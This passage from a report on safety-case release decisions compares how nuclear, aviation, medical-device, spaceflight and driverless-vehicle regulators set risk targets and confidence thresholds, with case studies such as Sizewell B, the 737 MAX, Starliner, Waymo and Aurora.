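The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for the company but expressly does not endorse its use of AI. It makes the company's safety protocol binding and requires all parties' written consent to change it, so the company can't loosen the physicians' checks alone. It also provides for outside auditors to receive data for "statistical validation". To make full use of the pilot's stages, the parties would need to count the physicians' corrections as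 well as the patients, and decide in advance how many corrections would delay the next stage or end the pilot.

An earlier Utah pilot led to a disagreement about withdrawal. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the programme in April, but the AI office declined. It adds that the reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. If both sides agreed on a numerical criterion, such as suspension after a set number of moderate-risk errors per 1,000 renewals, and on who would count the errors, they could check the record against it.

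## How nuclear, aviation, medical-device and spaceflight authorities decide

Utah's medical board and AI office had no agreed numerical threshold for suspending an AI that renews prescriptions. Regulators of reactors and airliners have had numerical safety targets for decades. They specify what evidence developers must produce and who must check it, but seldom how confident the regulator must be that a system meets the targets. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports that one British industry might reject a safety case that another would accept.

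### Britain's nuclear safety targets

Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) compare the risks in a nuclear safety case with two thresholds. Under its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the "basic safety level" for any one person's risk of dying from an accident at the site is one in 10,000 per year. The "basic safety objective" is one in a million per year, and inspectors don't usually press for improvements once the risk is below that.

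ONR also sets levels for how often accidents of different sizes may happen at one facility. Accidents that would give somebody off the site a dose above 1,000 millisieverts, enough to cause radiation sickness, should happen less than once in 10,000 years, and ideally less than once in a million years. For doses of 0.1 to 1 millisievert, which people get from natural radiation within a few months, the levels are once a year and ideally once a century. No single class of accident should contribute more than about a tenth of these frequencies. The infusion pump's release rule set a minimum confidence for each hazard for a similar reason, but ONR's limit applies to risk rather than confidence.

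Operators normally compare their best estimate of the risk with these levels. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, equates a best estimate with 50 per cent statistical confidence. A site can therefore meet the basic safety level when there is an even chance that its true risk is higher than the estimate.

The basic safety level isn't an absolute limit either. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition, an old plant above the level may keep running if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors should then ask for a plan to reduce it later, or consider shutting the plant down.

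### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even when they have met ONR's numerical levels. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a reactor has 40 years left to run, and a new valve would cut the yearly chance of a £10 billion accident from one in 100,000 to one in a million. The expected saving is £90,000 a year, or £3.6 million over 40 years. The operator must fit the valve if it costs £1 million and could probably refuse if it costs £100 million. At £5 million the cost exceeds the benefit, but perhaps not grossly, so the operator might still have to fit it.

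Most ALARP arguments start from established good practice in engineering and management rather than from a calculation like this. ONR expects operators to start there, then look for weaknesses and consider improvements. It has found that sites that follow good practice generally have risks that are at least tolerable.

ALARP helps a regulator demand cheap precautions, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. The calculation for the valve needs an estimate of the risk, and somebody has to decide whether to believe that estimate. Littlewood and colleagues recommended in 1998 that regulators include the level of confidence in the risk assessment in their definition of an "adequate" safety case. In its 2026 draft, ONR asks operators to use cautious assumptions that give "the required level of confidence", but it doesn't specify the level.

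Many people in the industry think ALARP has made regulation too cautious. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), disagreement over "reasonably practicable" has encouraged risk aversion and added cost and delay. In March 2026 the government accepted the Taskforce's finding that the system was slow and overly cautious.

ONR's draft keeps the legal duty but changes how inspectors enforce it. The draft replaces the basic safety objectives with "regulatory focus levels", and inspectors should not seek further improvements once a site meets them. ONR (2026) proposes raising the level for the yearly radiation dose to a person off the site during normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts, but keeps the levels for deaths from accidents the same. ONR plans to publish the final version in December 2026, according to its *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026*.

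The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed a bigger change. It wants to drop the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*. The maximum permitted doses would stay the same, but a "graded approach" would replace the general duty to go below them.

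### Limits on claims for nuclear software

ONR is stricter about confidence when a reactor's safety depends on software. Its guide for inspectors limits the reliability that an operator may claim for a single computer-based system. The limit depends on how important the system is to safety:

| Class of system | Probability of failure on demand that ONR will usually accept at first | Best claim with stronger evidence |
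|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

These claims need 95 to 99 per cent confidence. For the strictest claim, ONR gives about 46,000 tests without a failure for 99 per cent confidence, or about 7,000 for 50 per cent. An operator who stopped after 7,000 tests without a failure could claim only about one failure in 1,500 demands at 99 per cent confidence.

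ONR doesn't treat this statistical confidence as confidence in the whole safety case, and it bases its judgement mainly on how well the developers built and checked the software. Its guide divides this evidence into two parts:

- **Production excellence:** the developers followed suitable standards, managed quality well and tested every function. People who did not design the system checked that it met its specification.
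- **Independent confidence-building:** a team independent of the suppliers examined the finished software, preferably with different methods. It also reviewed the development process and the tests.

Strong evidence in one part can reduce what ONR expects in the other, but both must be sound. If the developers skipped a step, they can do extra work to compensate, but they can't also count that work as independent confidence-building.

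ONR also has a clear rule for contrary evidence. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, look for similar mistakes elsewhere, re-examine how the developers made them, and repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system is sound. The rule is sensible because a process that produced many known faults has probably produced some unknown ones.

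For a class 1 system, ONR expects developers to use the design and testing methods that IEC 61508 recommends for safety integrity level 4, the strictest of its four levels. Level 4 covers protective systems that fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, but ONR lets the operator claim no better than one failure in 10,000.

### How Sizewell B made up for doubts about its software

Sizewell B's designers planned a computer-based primary protection system with a required probability of failure on demand of one in 10,000. A minister told Parliament that inspectors would not consent to its use until the operator had made an acceptable safety case for the software (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System Software* (Ward, 1993) describes how analysts checked the code after it was finished.

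Experts still doubted the evidence, so the regulators settled for one in 1,000 and relied on safety margin in the rest of the plant instead of better software.

The plant had a second protection system that used no computers. Hansard (1989) records that the primary system was to protect against all faults and the secondary system against the more likely ones. Some invented figures show why this makes sense. Suppose a fault happens once in ten years and would cause a serious accident if both systems failed. If each system fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other, the accident will happen about once in 10 million years. The primary system alone gives the same result for a fault that happens once in 10,000 years.

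The two systems are easier to treat as independent because a software mistake can't disable both. They could still share other weaknesses, such as a badly maintained power supply. Littlewood and colleagues considered it unbelievable that two software systems would fail completely independently, so a second computer would have earned much less credit.

A critic could object that the regulators relaxed the requirement after the evidence fell short. If one in 1,000 was sufficient given the rest of the plant, the original requirement was stricter than necessary. But engineers under pressure to open a power station have a strong reason to find spare safety margin, so someone with no stake in the project should check any margin found this late.

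British regulators made similar demands of the UK EPR, a later reactor design from the French companies EDF and Areva. According to ONR, the companies agreed to add a backup system that does not use computers and to claim less reliability for the computer-based systems. ONR's later assessment shows that the companies then had to justify the new reliability figures for each system alone and for the systems in combination.

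### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators derived their best-known target from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one system-related accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided this rate equally among them, which limited each type of failure to one per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

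The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft designs. In August 2024 it revised its main rule on system safety, which now requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from any single fault. The second condition protects against errors in the estimated probability. An engineer who calculates that a part will fail once in 10 billion hours still has to show that the aircraft can survive its failure. The FAA doesn't specify how confident it must be in the calculated probability.

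Testing can't show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so the FAA doesn't require a failure rate for software. It accepts software developed under DO-178C, a set of guidelines written jointly by industry and regulators. The developers must meet a list of objectives, some of which need checks by someone independent. Rushby (2017), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance*, counts the objectives at each level:

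| Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | With independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 5 |

Level A has two more objectives than Level B, but 12 more of its objectives need independent checks. Level A also requires the most thorough testing of decisions in the code. Suppose the software lets the pilot reverse the engines' thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true.

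At Level D of DO-178C, developers don't have to write the detailed requirements that connect the software's overall purpose to its code. Rushby points out that this changes the argument as well as reducing the evidence, because an assessor must accept one large step instead of two smaller ones. Nobody has worked out how much confidence is lost. DO-178C warns against converting a software level into a failure rate.

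The best evidence for these guidelines is their record. In 2015 Rushby reported that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, although they had traced some to mistakes in the requirements themselves. But the guidelines contain no explicit explanation of why meeting the objectives makes software safe. A company that wants to use a different method therefore has little to compare it with.

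Under DO-178C, the guidance for aviation software, developers trace each part of the code to a requirement, but nobody can do that for the millions of learned numbers in a neural network. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed provisions for trustworthy AI, which cover machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them.

### How the 737 MAX passed certification

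The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight-control software called MCAS reacted to that one sensor's readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

MCAS did what its requirements specified, so even perfect compliance with DO-178C would not have prevented the crashes. The mistake came earlier, when Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That rating allowed the design to rely on a single sensor.

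The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the assumption left out the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The real crews had to deal with several at once. Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of regulators found that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

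Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had made many of the findings that the aircraft complied with the rules, and the panel saw signs that the company had put undue pressure on some of those employees. But more independent inspectors could have made the same mistake if they had started from the same hazard rating. They would have checked MCAS against the requirements for a major failure, which it met.

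The chain-of-confidence formula shows how little room there is for error in the hazard rating. Suppose the calculated risk is one in two billion per hour if the rating is right, and one in 100,000 per hour if it is wrong. To keep the overall risk within one in a billion per hour, the FAA would need to be 99.995 per cent confident in the rating. Boeing's assumption about pilots did not justify anything close to that level of confidence.

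The FAA also had no firm criterion for withdrawing the aircraft. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The agency grounded the fleet three days after the second crash.

In November 2020, after 20 months, the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service under these conditions:

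- MCAS must compare two sensors and switch off if they disagree. It may act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots must always be able to overpower it.
- Airlines must install the new software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers before using each stored aircraft again.
- Pilots must follow revised procedures and train in a simulator.

The new design depends much less on how quickly pilots react. The FAA also took over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX, which Boeing had previously done on its behalf. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of that job to Boeing, with the two issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks.

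### Medical devices: equivalence, benefit and risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses safety cases for infusion pumps, the kind of device in the running example. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Software faults and confusing controls were among the causes. In guidance completed in 2014, the FDA recommended that makers of new pumps submit an assurance case, with a main claim, an argument and evidence for how they had dealt with each hazard.

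The guidance doesn't include a confidence threshold, and the assurance case isn't the legal basis for release. Most infusion pumps reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new pump must have the same intended use. If its technology is different, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the older pump.

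This comparison is easier than estimating absolute risk, because the older pump has a record in hospitals. But the new pump can be only as safe as the standard it is compared with. Small losses of safety can also add up. If each generation of pumps were 5 per cent riskier than the last, and reviewers couldn't detect the difference, the risk would double in about 15 generations. The US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that 510(k) was not designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing it.

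The highest-risk medical devices, such as replacement heart valves, usually need full approval from the FDA. The FDA must have "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, which includes judging that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. In 2019 it published guidance on how much uncertainty to accept in this judgement. It may accept more uncertainty for a device that treats a serious disease with no good alternative, and ask the maker to collect further evidence after approval.

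This resembles the expected-loss calculation for the pump, but without numbers. A device that patients urgently need can justify a fairly low confidence threshold, while a bedside pump with many safe competitors deserves a much higher one because patients lose little if the FDA delays it. FDA reviewers adjust the threshold by judgement, so outsiders can't easily check whether they treat similar devices alike.

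The FDA has been more precise about what reopens a decision. A maker needs a new 510(k) clearance if a change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. That rule would be awkward for developers who often retrain their AI software. Under guidance completed in December 2024, a maker can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes what the maker may change, how it will test each new version and what results the version must achieve. If a version stays within the plan, the maker can release it without asking again.

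### Why NASA brought Starliner back empty

NASA required that the capsules carrying its astronauts to the International Space Station have no more than a one in 270 chance of losing the crew over a 210-day mission. Boeing's Starliner made its first flight with a crew in June 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Several of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, which made it harder to steer, but the crew docked.

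Engineers spent the summer firing a similar thruster on the ground. They found that heat could make a small seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but they couldn't reliably predict how the thrusters in orbit would behave on the way home. Boeing thought the capsule was safe enough for the crew, but in August NASA's managers decided to return it empty because they considered the predictions too uncertain.

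Any estimate of the risk on the return depended on the disputed model of the thrusters, so a probability of one in 270 couldn't settle the matter. Suppose the chance of losing the crew on the return was one in 1,000 if Boeing's model was right and one in 20 if it was wrong. The overall risk would be about one in 170 with 90 per cent confidence in the model, and about one in 670 with 99 per cent confidence. The engineers disagreed about how much confidence to place in the model, and more precise calculations with the same model would not have resolved that disagreement.

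NASA could also bring the astronauts home in a SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule, so the loss from refusing Starliner was fairly small. Still, the two astronauts had to stay months longer, and for about three weeks their only way out in an emergency was makeshift seating in another capsule. If Starliner had been the only way home, NASA might have been justified in using it despite the same doubts.

Starliner's safe landing in September 2024 doesn't show that NASA was too cautious. Even if the chance of disaster had been one in 20, the capsule would have landed safely 19 times out of 20.

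The later investigation was more critical of the decisions before the return. A 311-page report, released in February 2026, classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", NASA's most serious category (Michigan Public, 2026). The investigators found hardware failures, gaps in the testing meant to qualify parts for flight, leadership mistakes and cultural problems. Together these created risks that did not meet NASA's standards for human spaceflight (ARY News, *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA*, 2026).

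The investigators also found weaknesses in how NASA oversaw Boeing, as Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged that "NASA accepted [Starliner] and launched two astronauts to space", as quoted in Ex Terra JSC's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*.

NASA had warnings before the 2024 flight. Thrusters had also shut down during Starliner's uncrewed flight in May 2022, and NASA launched in 2024 with a known helium leak that it had judged small enough to accept. In November 2025 NASA changed Boeing's contract so that Starliner's next flight would carry only cargo. Boeing would then have to show that the repaired thrusters worked in space before Starliner carried a crew again.

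### The four regimes compared

None of the four authorities has a published confidence threshold for its main safety claim. ONR comes closest, but its 95 to 99 per cent applies only to reliability claims for software. The authorities rely more on protections that still work if a calculation is wrong, such as Sizewell B's second shutdown system or the FAA's ban on catastrophic single faults. The table sets their rules against the six parts of a release rule:

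| Part of the rule | British nuclear power | US civil aviation | US medical devices | NASA crewed flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and limit | Yearly risk of death below 1 in 10,000, and ALARP | Each catastrophic failure below 1 in a billion flight hours | As safe and effective as an existing device, or benefits outweigh risks | Loss of crew at most 1 in 270 per 210-day mission |
| Version and conditions | A particular plant and its operating limits | A certified design, and a certificate for each aircraft | A particular device and its intended use | A particular spacecraft and mission |
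| Confidence | 95–99% for software reliability; no overall figure | No figure | No overall figure | No figure |
| Minimum for each hazard | Each class of accident limited to about a tenth of the permitted frequency | A limit for each failure, and no catastrophic single faults | Judged case by case | Spacecraft should normally survive any one failure |
| Contrary evidence | Many software faults trigger a review of how developers made them | Developer must correct failures to comply | FDA can ask for more evidence or refuse | Managers must resolve a problem or accept its risk before flight |
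| Who decides, and what reopens the decision | ONR; plant changes, incidents and periodic reviews | FAA, with some checks by company staff; design changes and safety problems in service | FDA; significant changes and reports of harm | NASA managers; every new flight and problems during it |

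## How driverless vehicles are approved for release

Nuclear operators and aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before they put a new system into service. Developers of driverless vehicles often make the final decision themselves, because much of the law on these vehicles is unfinished. Several of them base the decision on a safety case. Waymo and Aurora have published detailed accounts of how they do this, but neither has disclosed how confident it must be that its vehicles are safe.

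### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Before each release it has to judge whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, and Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to do this. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that the company uses:

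| Criterion | What reviewers examine | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the hardware, the driving and the operation of the service | Analyses complete, and measures against excessive risks verified |
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses, rated by ease of attack and possible harm | Serious weaknesses analysed and reduced, or passed to others to handle |
| Verification and validation | Tests attached to each requirement | Tests passed, with any failure above "very low" risk tracked |
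| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start | A minimum score for each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions per million miles, by severity | Comparison with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Scenario tests and predicted violations | Minimum scores and target rates |
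| Vulnerable road users | Encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judgement against targets that depend on the context |
| High-severity risks | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | Adequate coverage and driving skill |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible effect | Every relevant bug dealt with |
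| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Each risk above "very low" reviewed and approved on time |
| Field safety | Problems with cars already in service | Prompt action, including suspension if necessary |

Waymo uses two human benchmarks. For collision avoidance, it compares its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. For the predicted collision rate, it uses data from human drivers, adjusted to make the comparison fair. A release could therefore crash less often than ordinary drivers but still do worse than an attentive driver in some situations, such as conflicts with cyclists.

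Senior staff at Waymo weigh the twelve results together rather than combining them with a formula, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet calculate a meaningful total for risks this varied. The company sets targets before each evaluation, but missing one doesn't automatically stop a release. A single event can still stop a release, and has in the past.

This lets the reviewers use judgment, for example when a car misses a target for slow driving because it drives cautiously near a school. It also lets strong results on one hazard make up for weak results on another, which a minimum confidence for each hazard would prevent. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens because Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They think industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum benchmarks. That is a reason not to propose one benchmark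 for everybody, but Waymo could still publish its own.

When reviewers compare the software's predicted collision rate with that of human drivers, they consider how confident they are in the difference. Favarò and colleagues don't specify how confident reviewers must be.

The expert responsible for each method recommends targets and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides whether to release the software. The board can also limit the number of miles the fleet may drive, divide those miles among cities and introduce the software gradually. If it is unsure how the cars will perform in dense fog, it can approve the release for clear weather only.

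Waymo's safety case argues that the twelve criteria, properly applied, will keep risk acceptable from one release to the next. The company then judges each release against the criteria. Waymo therefore doesn't have to write a new argument for every software update, but a mistake in the criteria could affect every release. To guard against this, people who did not develop the methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias, though all of them answer to the same company. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) had earlier described the reasoning behind the criteria.

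### Aurora's closed safety case

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks in spring 2025. It had promised not to start until it had "closed" its safety case. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how staff close each claim:

1. They decide in advance what evidence the claim needs.
2. Teams across the company collect the evidence.
3. Safety case leads assess it and can ask for more.
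4. They close the claim when the evidence meets or exceeds expectations.

The first step stops people from lowering the standard after they have seen the results. But according to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), when a test fails, staff identify the risk behind the failure, and the company then removes it, reduces it or has its Safety Review Board accept it. A closed safety case can therefore contain residual doubts. Aurora doesn't disclose how many risks the board accepted or how serious they were.

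For some of the evidence, Aurora's engineers examined fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. The engineers recreated these crashes in simulation and concluded that the system would have prevented all 29.

The simulations of the 29 crashes are good evidence that the system avoids some deadly human mistakes. They are much weaker evidence about mistakes that only a computer would make, because records of human crashes don't include those. The sample is also small. Even if the crashes were a random sample and the simulations were perfect, the testing formula would give 95 per cent confidence only that the system fails in fewer than one in ten such situations.

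Aurora's Safety Review Board, made up of senior leaders, makes the launch decision through what the company calls a "holistic assessment of safety". The chief executive is accountable for the decision. Aurora sets an acceptable level of performance for each launch but doesn't publish that level or any required level of confidence. It rehearsed the whole decision several times beforehand, partly to check that the process wouldn't approve a launch when it shouldn't. It also planned to start with one truck and then expand.

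In 2024, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited how Aurora manages safety, but the audit did not cover whether the truck was safe. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that Aurora shared its safety case with two federal agencies and several in Texas. Neither federal nor Texas law required any of these agencies to approve it.

The truck's manufacturer had more influence. Within weeks of the launch, Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that the truck was safe without one. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's second-generation trucks, which are based on a different manufacturer's vehicle, entered service in July 2026. These trucks can run without an observer, but Paccar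 and Volvo were still deciding whether to allow this in their own trucks, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026).

### What "93 per cent complete" means

Newer safety cases come with percentages that are easy to mistake for confidence. Kodiak, another trucking company, said its "Autonomy Readiness Measure" for long-haul driving rose from 84 per cent in February 2026 to 93 per cent at the end of August. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) explains that this is the share of claims and supporting evidence that the company considers materially complete. A competitor, PlusAI, reported "Safety Case Readiness" of 93.4 per cent ahead of a launch planned for 2027, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Aurora's similar measure stood at 97 per cent six months before its launch.

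These figures measure how much of the listed work is complete. A company could finish 93 of 100 claims and still not know whether the truck can stop for a pedestrian, if that is one of the other seven. Kodiak's remaining work was mainly final verification and validation, which could still reveal a serious problem. Even a figure of 100 per cent would show only that the company was satisfied with its evidence.

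Kodiak expected to finish the safety case and begin driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026. It already had 35 trucks running without anyone on board in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. Those trucks use the same core system as the long-haul service, so their record is relevant, but it can't replace evidence about busy motorways.

### How safe is safe enough?

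People have proposed three main safety targets for driverless vehicles. The easiest to explain is that they should crash less often than the average human driver. A stricter target compares them with a careful and competent driver. The third, "no unreasonable risk", appears in many industry standards and can include limits on the risk to particular groups of road users.

The average driver's crash rate can be much higher than a careful driver's. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted drivers do a tenth of all driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times the rate for careful drivers, so a vehicle that barely beats the average could crash almost twice as often as a careful driver.

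"No unreasonable risk" doesn't set a limit until somebody defines "unreasonable". *Risk Management Core* (2023) treats "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms, and uses acceptance criteria to define which risks are unreasonable. A developer that chooses its own criteria therefore also chooses how safe its vehicle has to be.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough to justify releasing driverless cars, partly because the average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. Driverless cars that killed 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians would reduce deaths by 30 per cent, but pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in the cars, would be 50 per cent more likely to die.

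Koopman's second reason is that people don't excuse a driver's negligence just because the driver has a good record. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a child, the company can't defend itself by pointing to crashes it prevented elsewhere. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have proposed holding the computer driver to the same duty of care as a human one. Koopman also points out that nobody has driven enough miles before release to know the vehicle's average crash rate, so a promise that it will be safer than human drivers is only a forecast.

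The main reply is that waiting leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), comparing the release of driverless cars when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In most of their scenarios, the earlier release saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. But the model assumes that the cars really are 10 per cent safer, which a developer has trouble establishing before release. The model is therefore a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but it gives less support for trusting a developer's forecast.

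Favarò and colleagues reject having to choose between average results and behaviour in particular events, and Waymo's criteria cover both. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly divides a safety argument into two parts, one about overall risk and one about risk in particular scenarios. This answers much of Koopman's objection, but the two parts can support different decisions. A rule that no group may face any extra risk could block a vehicle that saves a thousand lives because it adds one death among motorcyclists. And if a regulator divides road users into small enough groups, no developer will have enough data on all of them. It makes more sense to name a few groups in advance, including pedestrians and cyclists, and require a good explanation if the risk to any of them rises.

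### What the crash record shows

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Susan Paddock had already calculated how much driving it would take to prove a vehicle's safety. They used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as a benchmark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's true death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were about as safe as human drivers.

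In 2016 these distances seemed out of reach. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, enough to support strong conclusions about crashes that happen fairly often. Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over those miles. By August 2026 it was claiming 16 times fewer serious crashes, a reduction of about 94 per cent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, also found in July 2026 that Waymo's cars were far safer than human drivers.

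The exact difference depends on how analysts adjust for the many minor human crashes that police never hear about, and for Waymo's cars being newer than most and driving on particular streets. But an adjustment would have to be off by a factor of ten or more to reverse the result.

Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to show with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a one in four chance of none. The analyst also has to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. If that death counts against Waymo, the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Leaving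 it out would be fair only if analysts also left out deaths in crashes where the human driver was blameless.

A good past record may not apply to new conditions either. Walford reports that Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways in June 2026 after some entered construction zones. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) describes other problems across the industry, including robotaxis that drove around stopped school buses, froze on flooded roads and got in the way of police and other emergency crews. Most of these events don't show up in crash statistics, though someone may die if a robotaxi blocks the road and delays a fire engine.

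A developer also cannot rely on another developer's driving record. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had driven about 440,000 miles by June 2026. If none of those miles involved a serious crash, they would give 95 per cent confidence only that such crashes happen less than once in about 150,000 miles. Aurora would need over 600 times as many miles to reach Kalra and Paddock's mileage figure for deaths. For now, confidence in its trucks has to come mostly from simulation, engineering analysis and the rest of its safety case.

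### Which rules require a safety case

Lawmakers have mostly responded by asking developers for a structured argument instead of a set number of miles. These were the main rules in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Is a safety case required? | When is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Yes | No pass mark |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | A documented safety concept does a similar job | No unreasonable risk; suggests at most one death per 10 million hours |
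| UN regulations | Adopted in June 2026 | Yes | No unreasonable risk; no single numerical limit |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, but safety principles still in draft | The Act leaves the evidence to later rules | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers |
| US federal rules | No standard for automated driving yet | No | Makers certify that their vehicles meet ordinary vehicle standards |
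| US state rules | Vary by state | Usually not | Officials' judgement, or the developer's own statements |

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020. It sets out what a developer's safety case for an autonomous product should cover, from sensors to maintenance. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The standard has no pass mark by design, so a developer can comply with it and still have to decide how much risk to accept.

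The EU regulation comes closest to setting a numerical limit. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a guide, based on European accident data. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is reasonable. The regulation doesn't specify how much confidence the manufacturer needs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that vehicles meet the guide rate would take about 30 million hours without a death, or over two years of continuous driving by 1,500 vehicles, so a manufacturer can't do this by testing before release.

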